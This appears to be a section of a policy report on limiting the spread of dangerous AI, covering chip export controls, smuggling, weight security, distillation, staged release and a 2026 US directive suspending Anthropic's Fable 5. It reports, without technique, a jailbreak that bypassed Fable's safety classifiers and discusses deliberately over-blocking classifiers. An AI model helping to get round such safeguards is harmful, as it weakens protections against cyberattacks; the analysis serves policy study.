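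US policy on direct chip sales to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had developed to comply with export rules, but it lifted the restriction in July. Around the end of that year, President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026, his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, though approved chips were not necessarily delivered. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence.

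The current rule dates from November 2026. The Framework for AI Diffusion had rationed chips by country, whereas this rule mostly asks who will use them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Any data centre outside the United States needs licensed chips if it gives companies based in China, or in other embargoed countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.
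- A data centre that will not or cannot identify its customers counts as over the limit, and operators already above it must obtain licences within 90 days.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the buyer is, except American companies that report them. This brings the number of countries under such a requirement to about 45.
- Factories that fabricate or package advanced chips face stricter checks on whose designs they are making.

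The last part has also affected companies outside China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under it, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. The limit on rentals has a much larger gap, because it applies only to data centres abroad. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, two former White House officials discuss whether Chinese firms will move their rentals from Malaysia to the suburbs of Washington.

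Congress may go further. As of early December 2026, three bills were set to be added to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools and require American permission to service restricted machines already in China, giving America leverage because those machines need maintenance. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

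### Estimates of smuggling and rented compute

Several groups have estimated how many chips smugglers have taken into China, but nobody has counted them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) builds on that work and estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

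Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with chips reported as diverted from legitimate channels in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. In one such case, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch lowers the total because some allegations may be wrong, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

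That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence. The estimates also depend heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch puts that share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At a detection rate of 10%, the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%.

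Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not depend on detection rates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, although these figures cover just one route. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim from their own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power of Huawei's Horinger site. All these sources point to large-scale smuggling, but none is precise enough to establish its size to within a factor of two.

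Renting is easier to observe because the data centres are visible and only their tenants are in doubt. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* attributes about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 to rentals abroad. Among clusters big enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Three data centres in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that rentals would reach a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026. A week before its newer estimate, ChinaTalk was using two-fifths. The figures differ mostly because analysts estimate the rest of China's supply differently.

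ChinaTalk models how much closing this route would delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of compute in large clusters. The delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for each additional tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops, so the six months in the article's title would require the rule to stop roughly half of it. Licences, intermediaries and an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, could all shorten the delay. The delay in capabilities would probably also be shorter than the delay in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from published methods and from the outputs of stronger models.

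### Checking where chips are

Once an exporter has shipped a chip, it usually has no independent way to know where the chip is. The best-developed remedy is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most d = vt/2 from the server, where v is the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second. An answer within ten milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to a server in Singapore, over 2,500 kilometres away, without stealing the secret key that identifies the chip.

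*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges a central system of this sort, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust option. The system's cost would be feasible but not trivial. It would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, though the report warns that the system's shortcomings have had too little attention. One difficulty is that a chip that stops responding might be in China, broken, or in a data centre kept off the internet for good reasons, so someone has to go and check.

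The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet three months earlier, Nvidia had confirmed that it had built software to show which country its chips were in. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software.

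The bill leaves the Commerce Department to choose between signals, inspections and other methods, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text asks for "periodic" inspections, though only random or very short-notice ones would stop an operator from moving chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible.

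Even perfect tracking would not detect rentals, since a chip in Johor rented by a company in Beijing is still at its declared location. Only the data-centre operator can identify who is using it.

### Training a model and running one

These measures all target states and large companies. The situation is very different for a small group that wants to use a model someone else has already trained.

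To run a model, a computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, plus some working space. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. By longform.social's arithmetic, one server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 457 gigabytes for working space. Using fewer bits per weight reduces the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

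| Use or limit | Approximate size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One server that can hold a very large open-weight model | 8 chips | longform.social |
| Orders that one grey-market seller in China described | 200 to 300 chips | Epoch AI |
| Limit on unlicensed rental to Chinese companies | 750 H100s | The Vanguard USA |
| Smallest cluster counted as fit for frontier training | 2,000 chips | ChinaTalk |
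| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent | 100,000 chips | ChinaTalk |

The limit on rentals would allow more than ninety servers of eight chips each. It is deliberately high because the rule is meant to slow Chinese companies, and a limit low enough to cover a single server would also cover universities, clinics and start-ups. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls to protect privacy and ordinary business.

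A criminal group in Europe or America could rent a server by the hour or buy one second-hand, without needing a smuggler. Chip controls cannot stop such a group, as Toner's example of eight processors in a basement suggested, but they can limit how many actors train frontier models or run very large numbers of copies.

This conclusion could change, because newer models do better on hard problems when they spend more computation on each one, by reasoning at greater length, making repeated attempts or dividing the work among many copies. If causing serious harm took a lot of computation at run time, access to chips would matter even for an actor that already had the weights.

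Limited access to compute constrains campaigns against many targets much more than a determined attack on one. Each full run of the simulated network attack that the British institute used to test GLM-5.2 cost about $46. A thousand runs would cost $46,000, which many criminal gangs could afford. A million would cost $46 million and would probably need a cluster large enough for its owner or cloud provider to notice.

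A group with few chips can also make up for the shortage by running them for longer. If a job divides evenly among chips, eight chips can do in a hundred days what 800 do in one. Scarce compute therefore slows an attacker, which matters if defenders are repairing the same flaws in the meantime but hardly matters otherwise. The job also becomes cheaper over time. If the cost of reaching a given result falls five- to tenfold a year, as *The Price of Progress* estimated for standard tests, the $46 million campaign would cost between about half a million and two million dollars two years later.

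Limits based on processing speed may miss part of the growth in capacity to run AI. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory and the connections between chips also improved, but the November 2026 rule sets its rental limit by processing performance alone. Sastry and colleagues counted on computing power being quantifiable, but it is now harder to quantify for running models than it was for training them.

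Because heavy use of a model takes many chips, chip controls regain some of their effect against actors who quickly need an enormous number of runs from a capability so new that each attempt is still expensive. Cloud companies are best placed to apply these controls because they can see when an unfamiliar customer suddenly wants thousands of chips. The controls give little protection against a group that needs one good answer, such as a working exploit or a dangerous biological design. Some specialised biology models need so little compute that chip controls would hardly affect them.

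### Whether controls create rival suppliers

Critics of the export controls on chips argue that the controls work only while other countries depend on American technology, and that they push those countries to end that dependence. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

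Other evidence supports him. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. If V5 turns out well, it will show that a developer can train a frontier-scale model mainly on Chinese hardware.

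Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei is starting too far behind. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is held back because it has less high-bandwidth memory and gets less computing power from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch expects the gap in memory to narrow to 11 times, as Chinese factories expand, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to nine times. Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei at around 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, against about half a per cent now. On those figures, China could remain very short of compute even if Huawei doubled its shipments. Chinese software for AI chips is also buggy and poorly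 documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them.

The satellite comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Other countries could already make the satellite parts that American suppliers would no longer sell, but nobody outside the Netherlands can make an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The closer parallel would be Dutch, Japanese or Korean suppliers removing American technology from their products to escape American rules. Pressing allies too hard could cause this, and it would weaken American export controls more than anything Huawei is likely to do this decade.

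Selling more chips might not preserve China's dependence either. According to Epoch AI, China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restriction on the chip in 2025. That suggests Beijing wants its own industry whether or not American chips are available. Export controls probably speed up that effort by guaranteeing Huawei customers. But CFR estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Unlimited sales would immediately give China most of what the controls are meant to delay, and might not keep Chinese buyers dependent later.

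## Model weights, hosted access and research know-how

A group with eight good chips still needs a model to run on them. Developers spend many millions of dollars training one, but the result is a set of files. DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes would fit on a portable hard drive and take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit connection. Copying the files costs almost nothing, so control over a model's spread depends on who can reach the first copy.

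Keeping weights secret is therefore an excellent way to control a model's spread, but that control ends once they are published. People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. A developer can publish a withheld model later but can never take back a published one, which favours waiting while the danger is uncertain. But waiting also delays the benefits of publication. Outside researchers can study a published model more closely than a hosted one, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anybody, and no supplier or government can switch it off.

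Secrecy also has to hold at every developer with a comparable model, because it takes only one of them publishing its model to make the capability widely available. Suppose five companies have such a model and each has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Real companies watch each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

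### Theft and leaks

Model weights have leaked from developers that wanted to limit who had them. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers copies of LLaMA, the predecessor to Llama 2, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of its unpublished models. Both developers had given the files to people they trusted. If they had instead offered access through their own servers, the recipients would have had no weights to pass on.

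Stealing weights from a developer's own machines is harder. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
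| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND recommended keeping few copies of the weights, cutting the number of employees who can access them, and hardening the software those employees use to do so. It thought developers could not reach the fifth level without government help.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections it expected to stop most criminal groups, but it did not claim they would keep out states that specifically targeted it. That puts them at around the third level. One protection limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need almost eight days to copy a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which gives the security team time to notice.

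A state that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them to itself, so the capability might reach a rival army without reaching any criminals. A gang that steals them might sell them or threaten to publish them. In either case, the owner might not know about the theft and would keep vetting customers for a model that someone else was already running without restrictions.

### Training on another model's outputs

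A developer that sells access to a model has to show customers its answers, so a competitor can collect them by posing as a customer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee that month.

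Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from partners. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from a competitor that also campaigns for tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in a 2025 *Nature* paper. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

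Even if the accusations are accurate, they do not show how much the three companies gained. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These exchanges contain very little text compared with the trillions of words in a large model's training data, but the late stages of training use far less material. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could have mattered.

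Developers can make this kind of copying harder. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' full working from users since 2024, partly for competitive reasons. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, sends a weaker model some requests that look like distillation, according to Hawley in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*. But a request meant to train a rival can look exactly like an ordinary question, so developers have to look for patterns across many accounts. An imitator can make those patterns harder to spot by spreading its questions more thinly.

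### Staff and published research

Some developers reproduce a capability without copying the original model, as several did after GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Naver of South Korea announced a model of similar size a year later, and AI21 Labs of Israel followed in August 2021. The first model of that size that anyone could download, BLOOM, did not appear until July 2022, even though OpenAI had published the basic recipe just over two years earlier. More than a thousand volunteers worked on BLOOM, and France provided time on a public supercomputer.

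Knowing the method was not enough to train such a model. When Meta trained its own version, OPT-175B, on 992 chips, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta then published the team's logbook, which gave later developers some of the practical knowledge that research papers usually leave out.

Since then, leading American developers have become much more secretive, yet open models now trail them by months instead of years. Secrecy has probably slowed imitators, but not enough to keep the old gap. One reason is that a secret lasts only until one competitor rediscovers it and publishes. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek described a working method in its R1 paper, and anyone could then use it. Rivals also learn which approaches are worth the money just by seeing a leading company succeed.

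Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Their memory of which experiments failed may save a new employer months, even though they cannot memorise a model's weights. Governments have few good ways to prevent this. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the government could in principle restrict what a developer's foreign staff may see. Such a rule might protect some secrets, but it would also push experienced people towards employers abroad. The US government came close to testing such a rule in June 2026, when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models.

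### Hosted access and release to defenders first

A developer that hosts its model can check customers' identities more reliably when it has few customers. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint suggest that checks on ordinary users are easy to evade, whereas a company that serves a few dozen organisations can telephone all of them.

Anthropic used both approaches for Claude Mythos. It first limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for anyone else. Less than three months later, it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public model, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, have the same weights but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

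Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the classifiers.

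Such a system inevitably annoys many honest users. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. It would block about a hundred harmless requests for each malicious one. Many of the blocked users would be security professionals, who could avoid the blocks by being vetted.

OpenAI made a similar split in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model and the first it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. Anthropic has kept its own two tiers in later versions. That month it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and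 safeguards* (2026).

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government wanted a say in these staged releases. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

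An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30-day period comes before release to partners, and the general public may have to wait much longer. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes the review as compulsory, but the order says its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing or government clearance.

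Even so, developers would find it hard to ignore a voluntary review run by the NSA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much official machinery it creates, including the classified benchmarks. Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it was also willing to use compulsion.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

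Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House of concerns that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found one way to do it. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director then took part in about 24 hours of talks to try to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was narrow.

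The two sides describe the end of the talks differently. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the government gave the company 90 minutes to remove the model and had not told it of any national security threat beforehand, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Both accounts could be partly true, since a day of calls may well have ended in a short ultimatum.

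Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required the company to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

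With a single letter, the government got the most capable public model in the world withdrawn within hours, which no government could do to a model whose weights people had downloaded. Lutnick meant to exclude foreigners, but the order excluded Americans too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a check at the login page would not have been enough to keep foreigners out, because companies build these models into their own software, where a foreign employee or an automated system may use them indirectly.

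#### The dispute over the grounds

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers no new capabilities. In its tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, concluded that its findings should never have led to export controls. thezvi reprints her statement in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Over 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.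 The signatories argued that the controls took good tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

Officials were not persuaded. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that they felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns. Their best argument may have been that someone could find a more serious bypass later. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so even a minor bypass is some evidence that a serious one exists, and Anthropic itself expects somebody to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the same argument would justify stopping nearly every hosted model with dangerous abilities.

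Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes export control experts who doubted that he had the authority to act on it. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Anthropic replied that nobody in the government had raised this with it and that it blocks access from China. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the suspicion rests on anonymous sources. The government's technical case was weak unless it had better evidence that it kept secret.

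People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had ignored the new executive order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Others complained that it had released Fable before the government had set up the clearinghouse that the order called for. But under the order, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate repairs to software flaws and has no role in approving models. The agencies also had until about 1 August to design the voluntary review. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and agreed to it.

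Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) identifies two new legal claims in the directive. The first is that a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, is controlled technology. The second is that using a model over the internet counts as an export, although the Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

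#### The restoration

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that his letter did not mention Fable. For four days, Mythos 5 was available to these users while Fable, which had much heavier safeguards, was not available. This makes sense only if officials trusted a short list of known users more than any set of safeguards.

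The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to DW.

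The directive also seems to have changed how developers treated the voluntary order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to their safeguards. On the day of the partial restoration, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. No law required this, but refusing would have seemed risky after what had happened to Anthropic.

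### What the levers achieve while open models follow

A restriction may withhold little once good open models exist. A Chinese model that Lutnick could not withdraw was also able to do the tasks in Amazon's report. The gap is wider for the hardest tasks, where restrictions do delay people. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the cyber lag would place the open model GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best models of March or April, when Mythos Preview reached its first users. On that estimate, Project Glasswing's members had about half a year to find and repair flaws before outsiders had anything similar, if nobody stole the weights in the meantime.

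Each new model starts another such period, so staged release can keep defenders ahead even though each lead is temporary. Whether it does depends on which defenders get early access. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates, but it leaves the choice of partners to developers and the government. A volunteer in Brazil who maintains widely used software may matter more to everyone's security than another large American bank, and would be easier to overlook. The June directive made that problem worse by cutting off foreign defenders, which dismayed allied governments.

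Restrictions on a model also lose their value as open models improve. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily other people could learn it. By the first criterion, a jailbreak becomes less serious whenever someone publishes a better open model, because the attacker gains less from it. A cautious developer should therefore relax old restrictions as open models catch up, and save its strictest vetting for abilities that open models don't yet have.

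Keeping research secret probably delays a rival developer more than refusing it an account for a hosted model, since a published method can help the rival with every later model it builds. Secrecy about research does little to stop criminals, because they want a finished model.

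## What a criminal or terrorist still needs after getting the AI

A finished model supplies answers and, increasingly, working code. Someone who wants to use it to cause serious harm still needs enough knowledge to judge those answers, the hands-on skill to act on them, materials, money, an organisation that stays hidden, and a vulnerable target. AI can replace some of these far better than others.

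| What the actor needs | How AI can help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explains, plans and looks for mistakes | Noticing when the model is wrong |
| Hands-on skill | Gives advice on a problem the user describes or photographs | Practice, for anything physical |
| Materials | Helps with research and paperwork | Somebody has to sell the goods |
| Money | Makes fraud and extortion cheaper | Receiving and spending it untraced |
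| A hidden organisation | Does the work of some members | Discipline, loyalty and luck |
| An exposed target | Searches many networks for weaknesses | The owner may have closed them |

The actor has to complete every step, so his overall chance of success is P = p1 × p2 × … × pn, where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has a 50% chance of understanding what to do, a 5% chance of doing it properly by hand and a 20% chance of managing everything else. His overall chance is 0.5%. A model that gave him perfect understanding would raise it only to 1%, while one that raised his chance of doing it properly by hand to 50% would raise it to 5%.

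How much a model helps therefore depends on what was holding the person back. The formula also covers only a single attempt, but a group that can fail without anyone noticing can try many times.

### Novices in a laboratory

Tests on a computer reveal little about hands-on skill, because a model can answer an exam question about growing cells without anyone having to grow them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a Massachusetts laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

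The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

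Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five people without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse, and it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. So AI could have nearly doubled the number of successful novices, and the trial would probably have missed it.

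The result is still evidence against a huge effect. If the models had made novices five times as likely to succeed, about 25 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates is 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. But the finer measurements are mostly consistent with it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

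The models did worst when novices had to choose the right pieces of DNA. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and novices with AI requested the correct materials no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look.

A terrorist would have to buy supplies, hide them and combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial's participants did not have to do this because they were given a fully equipped laboratory. But they had to work alone, for at most four hours a day, and could not study at home, whereas a committed group could spend years on the problem and recruit a trained biologist.

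The models have also improved a great deal. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because Anthropic was describing people who already have staff and equipment, while Hong and colleagues studied untrained people working alone. A developer's assessment is also a different sort of evidence from a trial, because it relies heavily on expert judgement and on what a model can answer. Hong and colleagues found that good answers can overstate what a novice achieves in the lab.

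Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The 2025 result is a reasonable guide to what a novice could do with that summer's models, but it is weak evidence of what a skilled group could do with today's.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known example of a well-resourced group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum had tens of thousands of followers, several trained scientists, its own buildings and companies, and a fortune that some estimates put at hundreds of millions of dollars. It had far more resources than most terrorist groups, but it killed far fewer people than it wanted to.

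Aum tried for years to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, but its biological programme killed nobody. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The bacteria turned out to resemble a strain used in animal vaccines, and neighbours complained only of the smell. The chemical programme produced sarin, but the plant Aum built to make it in bulk never worked as intended. The subway attack used a batch members had made in a hurry because they expected a police raid.

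Drawing on interviews with imprisoned members, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues found in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) that the group's rigid hierarchy made it easy to start ambitious projects but hard to judge them honestly. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, gave important work to people he trusted, whether or not they were the best qualified. Members kept going after repeated accidents, but police pressure badly disrupted their work, even before the authorities understood what Aum was doing.

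AI would probably have helped most with errors of knowledge. A group that doesn't know why its material is harmless can waste years, and a good adviser might have pointed out the mistake. It is less certain how much AI would have helped with practical skill. Aum's scientists were better placed to use advice than the undergraduates in Massachusetts, since they could test it and recognise some of the wrong answers. But somebody still has to be there to repair a leaking plant, however good the instructions are.

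AI could not have fixed Asahara's judgement. It might have given his scientists a private second opinion, but they would still have had to tell him the bad news. It might also have let fewer people do the same work. That could help a group like Aum more than better chemistry would, because every additional member can make a mistake or talk to the police. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects AI, together with better robots and sensors, to let ever-smaller groups use violence effectively.

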